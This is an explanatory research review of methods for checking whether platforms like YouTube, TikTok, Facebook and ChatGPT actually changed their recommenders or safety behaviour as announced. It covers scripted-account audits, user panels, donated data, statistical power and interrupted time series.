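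Some of these changes had external causes. Tomlein and colleagues link the vaccine results to COVID-19, which had led to many new YouTube videos about vaccines since the first audit. Their chemtrails bots were shown a new Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title. A single busy channel affected the flat-earth results.

This audit does not contradict the one by Faddoul and colleagues. Its mid-2019 baseline comes from months after the pledge, and the raw share that Faddoul and colleagues measured had reached its low point in June 2019. If most of the improvement had already happened by then, a comparison between mid-2019 and 2021 would miss it. Faddoul and colleagues also simulated a new visitor who starts from a news channel, while this audit simulated a user who has just watched 40 conspiracy videos. YouTube could have improved recommendations for the first kind of user and done little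 for the second.

The topics differed too. Tomlein and colleagues tested five fixed theories, including two that YouTube had named in its announcement and that were already rare in the recommendations Faddoul and colleagues collected. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that nothing changed, especially when the earlier audit had only one run per topic.

### How the design of an audit changes its result

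Audits of YouTube have often contradicted one another. Some found that it leads users towards popular mainstream videos, and others that it leads them towards extreme ones. Chandio and colleagues tested whether the auditors' choices could explain the disagreement. They trained bots on either 32 fringe videos or 32 popular ones, then started each bot from one more video of either kind. Changing the starting video shifted the average popularity of the recommendations by 1.5 to 2.9 million views, while changing all 32 training videos shifted it by only 0.8 to 1.8 million.

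The most recent video therefore seems to matter more than a long history. Tomlein and colleagues' bots collected the recommendations beside the last conspiracy videos they watched, so the results probably reflect those videos as well as the bots' earlier watch history. An auditor who stops early will also see more popular videos than one who keeps clicking through recommendations. Chandio and colleagues found that recommendations beside the starting video averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth level averaged 6.0 million.

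Chandio and colleagues ran the bots they wanted to compare within seconds of each other, because new uploads make it hard to compare recommendations from different times. An auditor checking an announced change usually can't do this, since the old and new versions of the system do not run side by side. The next best option is to repeat an old audit exactly, which has proved difficult.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok's For You feed, the oldest more than three years old, in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, and another's was no longer accessible. One old script searched for videos about a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed its web pages and added many livestreams and adverts. It banned five of the team's bots during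 the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the team could not run the audit there.

The results also differed from those of the earlier audits, which had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. Two bots with identical scripts had feeds about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the oldest audit. TikTok may have changed its recommender, but the content had also changed, and nobody could separate the two effects without the old lists of recommended videos. A flaw in the earlier work may also have contributed, since some bots had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others.

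Mosnar and colleagues then used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records on their bots. The viewing histories matched their own data almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with accounts that people operated by hand through the website. The recommender may never have received those likes and follows, in which case the audit shows little about how much weight TikTok gives them.

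The choice of measure also affected the findings. When the researchers compared all the hashtags on recommended videos, the feeds of most bots in other countries were about a tenth as similar to the American feeds as the American feeds were to one another. When a single shared hashtag counted as a match, similarity to the American feeds was about 65%, compared with 80% to 90% among the American feeds themselves. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the data could make a company's change look large or small.

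Access has also become harder on YouTube. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that many early audits relied on functions in YouTube's API that the company no longer offers. Those audits can't serve as the baseline for a later comparison unless someone rebuilds them by other means.

### Recent audits of TikTok

The largest recent audit is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which set up 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts were trained by watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then spent six days on the For You feed. Some of the Georgia accounts skipped the training and served as neutral controls. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic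 accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats.

Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on visible engagement, such as likes and follower counts. None produced as large a gap. This rules out some simple explanations, but the researchers write that the cause could still lie in TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or elsewhere. The training videos were also not perfectly matched. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders.

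The feeds also became more partisan as the election approached, although the training channels stayed almost the same. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot determine whether TikTok changed anything, since users may have become more partisan as voting drew near. The weekly series used the same script for half a year and still could not separate changes inside TikTok from changes outside it.

Such a series takes a lot of work. In the same study, the team ran its bots on real phones, gave each phone a false location and reset it to factory settings every week. Of 567 attempted runs, only 323 were usable. After 11 November 2024 TikTok stepped up its detection of bots, and the team could not study the period after the election. If a platform steps up detection around the time of an announced change, auditors lose the data from after the change that they need for their comparison.

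In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to decide which videos each bot should watch, like and bookmark. They ran 64 accounts in September 2025 and four more in January 2026. In one experiment they trained each account on a single disputed topic, with eight accounts per topic, and also had the accounts watch any cooking videos they came across. Over 15 days, the accounts trained on American politics came across 5,117 political videos. Those trained on vaccines came across 126 videos on their topic, and those trained on climate change came across six.

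Hashtags about vaccines and about American politics are similarly popular on TikTok, so popularity alone does not explain the gap. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. But part of the drift towards cooking came from their own script, because the bots watched every cooking video in full and liked it. The audit also has no earlier baseline, so it can't show when any suppression began.

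The four accounts from January 2026 watched left-leaning and right-leaning political videos equally. The left-leaning share of the partisan videos in their feeds rose from about 85% to about 90%. Comparing this with the Republican skew of 2024 cannot show that TikTok switched sides, because the two studies used different methods. Ibrahim and colleagues used the phone app and trained each partisan account on one party, while Pecher and colleagues used the website and trained these four accounts on both sides. The accounts that Pecher and colleagues trained on only one side showed no significant difference between left and right. Pecher and colleagues also suggest that events in the United States may have made left-leaning videos more popular that month.

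Researchers have also begun to audit other parts of TikTok. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a test of whether the order of comments depends on a user's politics. Before comparing comments, the researchers check each account's For You feed to confirm that TikTok has picked up the political leaning they tried to give the account. Without this check, an auditor could mistake a failure to train the accounts for a neutral algorithm. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors, argues that scripted accounts can also help verify the compliance audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms.

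### Which of the four questions scripted accounts answer

Scripted accounts can show that a recommender's output has changed if someone ran the same script before and after the change. They can also show whether the output changed as the company claimed, but only for the kind of user the script imitates and the labels the auditor chose. Faddoul and colleagues showed both for new visitors to news channels.

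It is harder to establish whether the company caused the change, but a staged launch would help. In June 2019 YouTube still hoped to bring the change to more countries by the end of the year. Suppose an auditor had run the same scripts in the United States and in a country without the change. If the share of conspiracy videos fell from 8% to 3% in the United States and from 8% to 6% in the other country, external causes would probably account for 2 of the 5 points and YouTube's action for the other 3. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Faddoul and colleagues sent all their requests from American addresses, so they could not make this comparison.

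Scripted accounts can't establish what the objective is. The sudden disappearance of ten channels looks more like the result of a demotion rule than of a new ranking objective, but a ranking model trained on evaluators' judgements might also have dropped them. Some objectives are especially hard to test with bots. YouTube said in its 2019 announcement that it had earlier moved from counting views to "viewer satisfaction", which it measured partly through surveys. A script can watch a video to the end and click "like", but it feels no satisfaction, so researchers need real users to find out whether recommendations satisfy people better than they used to.

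## Panels of real users and donated data

A panel can capture everything on the user's screen, including recommendations the user ignores, but it provides a baseline only if it was running before the change. Files that users donate can cover the period before the change even if nobody was studying the platform then, but they contain only what the company keeps and releases.

### Facebook's promise about political groups

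In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that the company had stopped recommending political groups to users. Facebook's own research had suggested that such recommendations steered people towards divisive and extremist content. The company repeated the promise on 6 and 11 January 2021, according to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology.

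The Markup could check the promise because its panel, Citizen Browser, was already running. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) explains the design. A survey company invited a representative sample of American adults, and The Markup paid those who joined. Each panelist installed an application on a desktop or laptop computer and signed in to Facebook through it. One to three times a day, the application opened the homepage and the pages that suggest groups, saved what it found and removed names, photos and comments. It did not record what panelists did on Facebook.

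About 95% of the people The Markup approached did not join. Those who did were older and more educated than the public, and 61% had voted for Joe Biden and 28% for Donald Trump.

The Markup found that in December 2020, 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to the panel's more than 1,900 members were political. Reporters decided whether each group was political from its name, description, rules and recent posts. Almost a quarter of the 100 groups recommended most to Trump voters were political, compared with 15 of the 100 recommended most to Biden voters. The panel had too few Trump voters, so the overall count was probably too low. Even so, an unrepresentative panel could show that Facebook was still recommending political groups after saying it had stopped.

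On 27 January 2021 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would permanently stop recommending political groups. The Markup then examined the period from 1 February to 1 June, when the panel had 2,315 members. Only one of the top 100 groups was now political. Yet The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* reports that just under a third of the panelists had received at least one recommendation for a political group. For this second figure, reporters searched the names of all the recommended groups for words such as "Democrat" and "Republican" and for the names of members of Congress, then removed false matches by hand. They probably missed many political groups whose names contained none of these words.

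Facebook replied that it had recommended over 75% of the groups on The Markup's list to only one person each. The company said that even if recommending every group on the list was a mistake, those groups made up just 0.2% of the groups it had recommended to the panel.

Both figures can be right. Facebook recommended more than 460,000 groups to the panel, or about 200 per panelist. If each recommendation had an independent 0.2% chance of being for a political group, 33% of panelists would have received at least one (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). This is only a rough check, because many panelists received recommendations for the same groups. But it shows how a company that counts recommendations and a journalist who counts affected users can describe the same failure very differently.

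The fall from 12 groups to one suggests that Facebook had done something. The panel alone could not establish this, because the election had ended and interest in political groups may have fallen as a result.

### The explanation in the leaked documents

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, later gave Congress internal documents that explained both the failure and the improvement. The Markup reports that a Facebook team began investigating the "leakage" on 19 January 2021, the day the first article appeared, and found two main causes.

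The first was a delay. Facebook updated its list of political groups in real time, but its recommendation systems used stored copies, some of which updated only every 24 to 48 hours. The second was how Facebook defined a political group. Its filter looked only at content from the previous seven days, so a group that posted nothing political for a week came off the list and Facebook could recommend it again. As a result, the list had a "12% churn". Almost 90% of the views of political recommendations that Facebook counted during the investigation came from this daily turnover.

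Suppose the members of a group named after a presidential candidate discuss only recipes for a week. The group drops off the list, and Facebook starts recommending it. When the members return to politics, the group goes back on the list, but Facebook may keep recommending it for up to two more days because of the stored copies. By Facebook's definition, only the recommendations in those two days are mistakes. The Markup also considered a group's name and description, so it would count the earlier recommendations too.

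On 25 January a Facebook employee declared the problem "mitigated". Facebook's internal data and the panel both showed that the recommendations had almost disappeared. The fall came within a week of the start of the investigation, and this timing is much better evidence that Facebook caused it than the panel's figures alone. The recommendations had returned by June.

The panel revealed the failure but not its cause. The Markup had acknowledged from the start that it could not determine why Facebook showed a user any particular item. It could rule out the explanation that Facebook was just recommending groups that people's friends had joined. Only 1.4% of the political group recommendations shown to Trump voters, and 2.4% of those shown to Biden voters, were for groups that included one of the person's friends. But The Markup could not tell from the data whether the update was slow, the classifier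 was bad, or Facebook had never tried to keep its promise.

Both causes were in the filter, so Facebook could have fixed them without changing its recommender's objective. The same problem arises when an AI company promises that its chatbot will no longer discuss some subject. A panel of users could catch the chatbot still discussing it, but could not show whether a classifier had missed those answers or the company had never retrained the model.

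### Changes to the platform and to the panel

A panel's software has to recognise the parts of a web page, and companies often redesign their pages. In September 2021 Citizen Browser began to collect less data. The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021) traced the drop to superfluous text that Facebook had added to the labels screen readers use to describe a page to visually impaired people. Facebook denied making any change to block research. The same update sharply reduced the data reaching the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that collects political adverts from volunteers, until its team found a fix.

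If an update that makes the software lose posts coincides with an announced change, researchers may mistake the lost data for an improvement. Comparing the share of political posts instead of their number helps only if the software loses political and other posts at the same rate.

The members of a panel change too. The Markup recruited new panelists as others dropped out, so part of any difference between December and June could come from the new recruits. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only people present in both periods, though this makes the sample smaller.

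Citizen Browser was also collecting data when Facebook lifted its ban on political adverts before the Senate elections in Georgia in January 2021. The Markup found that partisan content then crowded out traditional news in users' feeds. The date of the change was known, and the panel had baseline data from before it.

### A randomised test with YouTube users

Volunteers can also take part in experiments. In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla study, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's user controls with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four of the groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal that differed by group: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the viewing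 history. In the control group the button did nothing, and the sixth group did not see it.

The researchers then counted later recommendations that resembled a video the volunteer had rejected. The control group showed how many of these YouTube would have made anyway. Mozilla reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, while removing the video from the history prevented 29%, disliking it 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

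The last figure is far below the 88% that Liu and colleagues measured on the homepage, using bots that had watched a single topic. Real users presumably have more varied histories and may keep watching videos like the ones they rejected. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* found that such watching matters on TikTok. When scripted accounts stopped marking a topic as "Not interested" and watched it again, the topic often dominated their feeds again.

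Mozilla's experiment tested existing controls, but the same design could test an announced change. Suppose YouTube announced that "Not interested" would have a stronger effect, and a repeat of the experiment found that it now prevented 40% of unwanted recommendations. New videos or world events would be unlikely to explain the result, because they would also affect the control group. A similar experiment could randomly assign chatbot users to turn a memory setting on or off. But outsiders cannot randomly assign people to a model with the old or new training target unless the company still offers both.

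### What a donated TikTok history contains

European data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. According to *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), a TikTok export includes the videos the person watched, when each one started, and the person's likes, searches, shares and comments. The viewing history identifies each video only by its link, so researchers have to look up what the video was about.

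Many of the videos in donated histories have disappeared by the time researchers look them up. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) describes the histories of 347 donors, who had watched 4.9 million different videos. The researchers could find details for only 4.1 million, because users had deleted the others or made their accounts private. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), the researchers recovered details for about 70% of the videos in each history.

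These gaps can distort a comparison over time, especially if the platform itself removes harmful videos. Suppose conspiracy videos made up 80 of the 1,000 videos a donor watched before a change and 50 of the 1,000 watched after it. By the time researchers look up the older videos, half of the conspiracy videos and a tenth of the others are gone. They find 40 conspiracy videos among the 868 that remain, or 4.6%. If all the newer videos are still available, the later share is 5%, so a true fall from 8% to 5% looks like a small rise.

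The period an export covers also limits the baseline. TikTok provided only the last 180 days of history when Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) collected data for *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*. If the company changed its recommender on 1 March, a donor who requested the file on 1 June would have about three months of viewing from before the change, but one who requested it on 1 October would have none. To study the 2026 change in TikTok's ownership with such files, researchers would have needed donors to request them within about six months of the change.

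Few people donate their data. Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and invited them all to share it for at least $5. Of these, 187 took part, and 107 provided usable histories. The team required at least 90 days of activity, which excluded occasional users.

None of these TikTok studies tests an announced change. Yang and colleagues, for example, studied whether usage records could identify people likely to be addicted to the app. The same records could support a before-and-after comparison if researchers collected them soon enough and looked up the videos immediately.

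### Where chatbot logs come from

Researchers have several collections of real chatbot conversations, each with different gaps. WildChat contains 4.7 million conversations from a third-party service that passes users' messages to OpenAI's models through the API. The service's users know that others will read their conversations, which may affect what they ask. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost 95% of these users had only one conversation. Because the service uses the API, its logs may not show changes that OpenAI makes only to the ChatGPT app. ShareGPT contains only conversations that users chose to share.

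ChatGPT's export provides a longer and more complete record. Karnam and colleagues collected exports from 300 people, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Their dataset, InVivoGPT, covers December 2022 to January 2026 and contains 825,000 turns, each a message and its answer. The most comparable WildChat users had fewer than half as many turns. When they wrote most of these messages, the InVivoGPT donors had no reason to expect that researchers would read them.

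Donors still differ from other users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study that recruited only experienced survey-takers who used ChatGPT. Even so, only 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared people who did and did not donate logs from Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Long-standing users, single people and those who disclosed more to the chatbot were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely to. A sample like this could contain unusually many conversations about distress.

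The same study, however, let donors remove sensitive passages before sharing their data, and these may be the ones a safety researcher most needs. The concern for privacy is justified, since *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) found privacy risks in 8% of about 100,000 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared.

Protecting donors also makes it harder to check a result or reuse a baseline. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the researchers kept no link between donors and their files, so they could not delete a donor's history on request. Karnam and colleagues do not share their data with third parties and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. If OpenAI announces a change after that, another team will have to find new donors.

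### Which system gave the answer

To compare answers before and after a change, researchers need to know which version of the system produced each answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes records from 36 students in which each row has the text and time of an exchange but no model name. The date alone doesn't reliably show which model was used, because different users can have different models on the same day.

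The exports that Karnam and colleagues collected include the model's name, but a name can cover more than one version. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares GPT-5 after an October update with the GPT-5 of 15 August. If an export labels both as GPT-5, researchers have to separate them by date, and a gradual release would make that separation less exact. OpenAI also says it sends some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so an improvement may come from the routing software rather than from a better model.

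A transcript may also omit some of what the model received. ChatGPT stores information from conversations that may be useful in later ones, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studies these memories using InVivoGPT. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which record earlier signs of danger for a limited time and which the model receives only when there is a serious safety concern. Two people could therefore send the same message to the same model and get different answers for reasons that do not appear in either transcript.

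### Before-and-after comparisons in donated chats

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a chatbot's safety behaviour has changed in real use. The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, covering December 2022 to February 2026. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. The researchers used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. They gave each conversation the score of its worst answer and called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

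About one in five health conversations was high-risk. Among conversations handled by a single model, the high-risk share rose with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. If users had kept asking the same questions, the rise would be strong evidence that the advice had become less safe for much of the period.

But users may also have changed their questions. In this study, questions about symptoms and existing conditions led to high-risk conversations 33% to 48% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. Suppose the rates are 40% and 10% for every model. If questions about symptoms and conditions rise from a fifth of health conversations to half, the share of high-risk conversations rises from 16% to 25%, even though no model has become worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing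 models on the same type of question, but people may still describe more serious symptoms as they come to trust the chatbot.

The rating method adds some uncertainty. One of the researchers read a sample of conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that the Google model had marked as high-risk. This suggests that the model had few false positives, but does not show how many dangerous answers it missed. If it detected faults more easily in newer models, that alone could create a trend.

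The ratings also depended on how much the rater knew about the user. When the researchers supplied relevant facts from the person's earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Exercise advice that is harmless for most people may be dangerous for someone who has mentioned recent surgery. Donated histories can supply this context, which a single published transcript lacks.

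Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. This could mean that newer models make more suggestions, but the measure also depends on whether users accept them and on how long the conversations are. If a user follows a suggestion in 10% of turns, the chance of following at least one is 19% in a two-turn conversation and 47% in a six-turn conversation. Counting the model's suggestions per turn would be a better test of whether the model has changed.

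People's habits changed over these years. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations about health was a third higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and that conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion became longer. The user base also changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports growth across age groups, in more countries and among people with typically feminine names. Following the same donors over time removes the effect of new users, but not the effect of existing users changing their habits.

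*Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes the general point that logs of this kind are realistic but not designed to establish causes. A researcher can address this by taking real questions from donated logs and sending each one to both the old and the new version of a model. Because the questions are the same, any difference in the answers must come from the system or from chance. The researcher would need the donor's consent and access to the old version, and would have to reproduce any memories that had influenced the original answer.

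### How many users a panel needs

Panels are least useful for rare conversations, which are often the subject of safety announcements. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed. Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) nor its May post about safety summaries gave a newer figure.

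At that rate, a panel of 2,000 typical users would include about three people with such a conversation each week:

2,000 × 0.0015 = 3

Suppose ChatGPT answered all three badly before an update, and the update halved the weekly average of bad answers from 3 to 1.5. If the number varies at random around its average, about 20% of weeks before the update would have one bad answer or none, and about 19% of weeks after it would still have three or more. Comparing one week before the update with one week after would therefore give almost no evidence of the change.

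The chatbot presumably responds well in many of these conversations, so the panel would see even fewer bad answers. The table shows how long a panel of 2,000 would have to run to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that each of the three people has one relevant conversation a week and that all the conversations are independent.

| Bad answers before and after | Conversations needed in each period | Weeks needed in each period |
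|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 58 | 19 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 | 66 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 906 | 302 |

In the middle row, the panel would have to run for more than a year before the update and more than a year after it. OpenAI would probably have changed the model several more times by then. To get the same result from 12 weeks on each side, researchers would need about 11,000 panelists. They would need even more if a few people had most of the relevant conversations, because conversations from the same person are not independent.

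Finding the conversations is also difficult. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the other panelists, it will produce about 20 false alarms a week alongside the three genuine cases. OpenAI describes the same problem with its own detection, and accepts some false positives to miss fewer genuine cases. An outside team would have to read all the flagged conversations, including private ones that have nothing to do with suicide.

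Donated histories provide more data because each donor can supply many weeks of conversations at once. If 2,000 people donated a year of conversations from before the update and a year from after it, researchers could expect about 156 relevant conversations in each period. That would be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 25%, but not enough to reliably detect a fall from 20% to 10%. Neither Karnam and colleagues nor Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited as many as 2,000 donors.

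Researchers need far fewer people to study common behaviours. ChatGPT suggested how to continue in about 43% of the turns that Karnam and colleagues studied, so their 300 donors provided hundreds of thousands of examples. With a similar sample, researchers could detect a fall in everyday flattery if they could agree on what counts as flattery and allow for changes in what people ask.

OpenAI can study rare conversations more easily than an outside panel can because it has so many users. It reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people. An outside panel might need years to detect an improvement like the one OpenAI claimed in October 2025 for conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the company can measure it within days.

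## Public activity before and after a known date

Posts, shares and view counts often stay public for years, so researchers can sometimes build a baseline without scripted accounts or volunteers, even long after a company has changed its system. But these counts mostly record how people reacted to what a platform showed them, and news, fashion and technical faults affect them too.

### How an interrupted time series works

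Researchers usually analyse such counts with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a known date with the trend after it. In its simplest form, they fit this equation:

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Here y is the daily count, such as the number of links people post to a set of videos. The day number is t, and the change happens on day T. D is 0 before that day and 1 from then on. The coefficients have the following meanings:

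- a is the level at the start.
- b is the daily trend before the change.
- c is the sudden jump or drop on day T.
- d is how much the daily trend changes after day T.

Suppose people post 1,000 links on the first day, and the number then falls by 1 a day because the videos are getting old. Even if nothing happens on day 100, the daily average for the next 100 days will be 100 links lower than for the first 100. Comparing only the two averages would show a fall of more than 10%, whereas the regression attributes that fall to the existing trend, b.

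Suppose the company does act on day 100, with c = −50 and d = −2. On day 160 the old trend would have given 840 links, but people post only 670. Of the 170 missing links, 50 come from the sudden drop and 120 from 60 days of the steeper trend. Switching a system over in one day should mainly affect c, while a gradual launch should mainly affect d.

A comparison series is a second count that the change should not affect. If links to cookery videos also drop suddenly on day 100, the cause is probably something that affected both kinds of video, such as a technical fault. The method still assumes that nothing else began affecting only the first series around the same time.

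### Links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit

YouTube's January 2019 pledge left borderline videos on the site, so people could still share them elsewhere. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020), Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues tested whether people shared them less often after the pledge. They searched a 1% sample of Twitter and a large archive of Reddit posts for links to YouTube, covering four months on either side of the announcement.

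The first version of the study followed three sets of videos. One contained 40,764 videos from 69 politically extreme channels, which an earlier researcher had named the Alternative Influence Network. The second contained 2,070 videos that were popular in Reddit's conspiracy forums. The third was a placebo set of 774 makeup videos, which YouTube had no reason to demote. After the announcement, links to the extreme channels fell by about 0.3% a day on both platforms, and links to makeup videos did not change significantly. But links to the conspiracy videos did not fall on either platform, and on Twitter they rose by about 27%.

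In the version they published in 2021, Buntain and colleagues replaced the forum videos with 6,752 videos that Faddoul and colleagues had labelled as conspiratorial. They also added every video they could find from 80 channels that had produced many of these, and used mainstream news videos instead of makeup videos as the comparison. The table gives the statistically significant estimates.

| Videos | Twitter, daily trend | Reddit, daily trend | Reddit, sudden change |
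|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | −0.79% | −0.59% | None |
| Extreme channels | −0.36% | −0.33% | None |
| Conspiracy channels | None | None | +16% |
| Mainstream news | +0.23% | +0.12% | +10% |

None of the four sets had a significant sudden change on Twitter. YouTube had promised a gradual launch, so if the pledge had worked, one would expect the trend to change without a sudden drop.

The figures for conspiracy videos are weaker evidence than they look because Faddoul and colleagues had collected the videos from YouTube's recommendations. A conspiracy video uploaded in May 2019 could enter the set only if YouTube still recommended it widely. When YouTube cut these recommendations, fewer new videos would have entered the set, so links to the set could have fallen even if people were sharing as many conspiracy videos as before. The sets built from whole channels avoid this problem.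 In those sets, links to the extreme channels declined, but links to the conspiracy channels did not.

Buntain and colleagues' equation also has no term for the existing trend, b·t. Its terms for the total number of YouTube links and the previous day's count for the set partly make up for this, but a decline that began before January could still look like an effect of the announcement.

The timing raises a further doubt. Buntain and colleagues cite a report that the extreme channels' share of recommendations fell from 7.8% to 0.4% in February 2019, but links to these channels tapered off only in mid-May. YouTube announced a ban on videos glorifying Nazi ideology in early June and might have begun removing some before then. Such removals probably don't explain the decline, since about 92% of the videos were still on YouTube in July. Viewers' interests could have shifted, or Twitter and Reddit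 could have taken their own action.

On 1 February, one week after the pledge, YouTube also removed an unrelated feature that automatically posted creators' activity to Twitter, and the share of tweets with a YouTube link dropped sharply. Buntain and colleagues therefore modelled each set relative to all YouTube links. This would not fully solve the problem if extreme channels had used the feature more than others, but the similar trend on Reddit suggests that removing the feature was not the main cause.

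Choosing a comparison series involves a trade-off. News videos resemble conspiracy videos in subject, but YouTube may have recommended more news to fill the gaps its pledge had created. Comparing the two would then exaggerate the fall in conspiracy videos. Makeup videos avoid this problem, but they are less likely to respond to political events as conspiracy videos do.

### TikTok after its change of ownership

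On 22 January 2026 a group of mainly American investors, including the software company Oracle, took majority control of TikTok's US business. Users soon accused the new owners of suppressing posts about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the immigration agency ICE, and Alex Pretti, a protester killed in Minneapolis. Eight academics, several at New York University, tested the accusations in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026).

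Researchers counted public TikTok posts from 1 to 29 January that contained political keywords such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and used "recipe" and "oscar" as comparisons. Posts on all the topics fell to almost zero on 25 January, and total views of both political and non-political videos also fell sharply before starting to recover. Political censorship would not explain the drop in recipe posts. TikTok blamed a server outage, and a severe winter storm was causing power cuts at the time in Virginia, where Oracle has data centres.

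The comparison is good evidence about the sudden drop, but the academics could not rule out a change to TikTok's recommender. Their keywords did not separate posts for and against Donald Trump. If posts critical of Trump received a fifth of all views of videos that mention him, and TikTok cut those views by half, total views for the keyword would fall by only 10%. That would be hard to notice in a week already disrupted by an outage. Users also said TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein" in private messages, which the academics could not access.

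TikTok said it had made no changes to its algorithm since the new investors took over, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, said TikTok could say almost anything about its algorithm "and we can't verify it". He thought outsiders could detect a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political content, but that subtle changes were nearly impossible to detect without more data. The new company planned to retrain the algorithm on Americans' data. If it did this gradually and announced no date, researchers would not know which date to compare activity before and after.

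In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) looked for suppression of one political side. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026. The accounts took opposing sides on ICE, Trump, or Israel and Palestine. The researchers divided each video's views by the account's follower count to make large and small accounts easier to compare.

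When the researchers treated all 556,946 hourly records as independent, the difference between the two sides appeared to have a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of arising by chance. But a video's total barely changes from one hour to the next, so most of the extra records add little information. When they used one value per account, the difference disappeared. The apparent difference also reflected account size and language, since the side that seemed suppressed had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

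Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out moderate or large differences in reach between opposing sides in videos about Trump and about Israel and Palestine, but had too few videos about ICE to draw a conclusion. They had no data from before January, so they could not test whether the new owners had changed anything. If TikTok had reduced the reach of all political videos equally, they would have found no difference between the sides.

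In an interrupted time series, counts on neighbouring days tend to be similar, and a researcher who ignores this will be too confident that a change is real. Collecting hourly counts instead of daily ones does not solve the problem.

### An experiment during Facebook's emergency changes

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems, but a change to the platform can still alter what their results mean. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and co-authors randomly assigned some consenting Facebook users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while a control group kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. In 2023 they reported in *Science* that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

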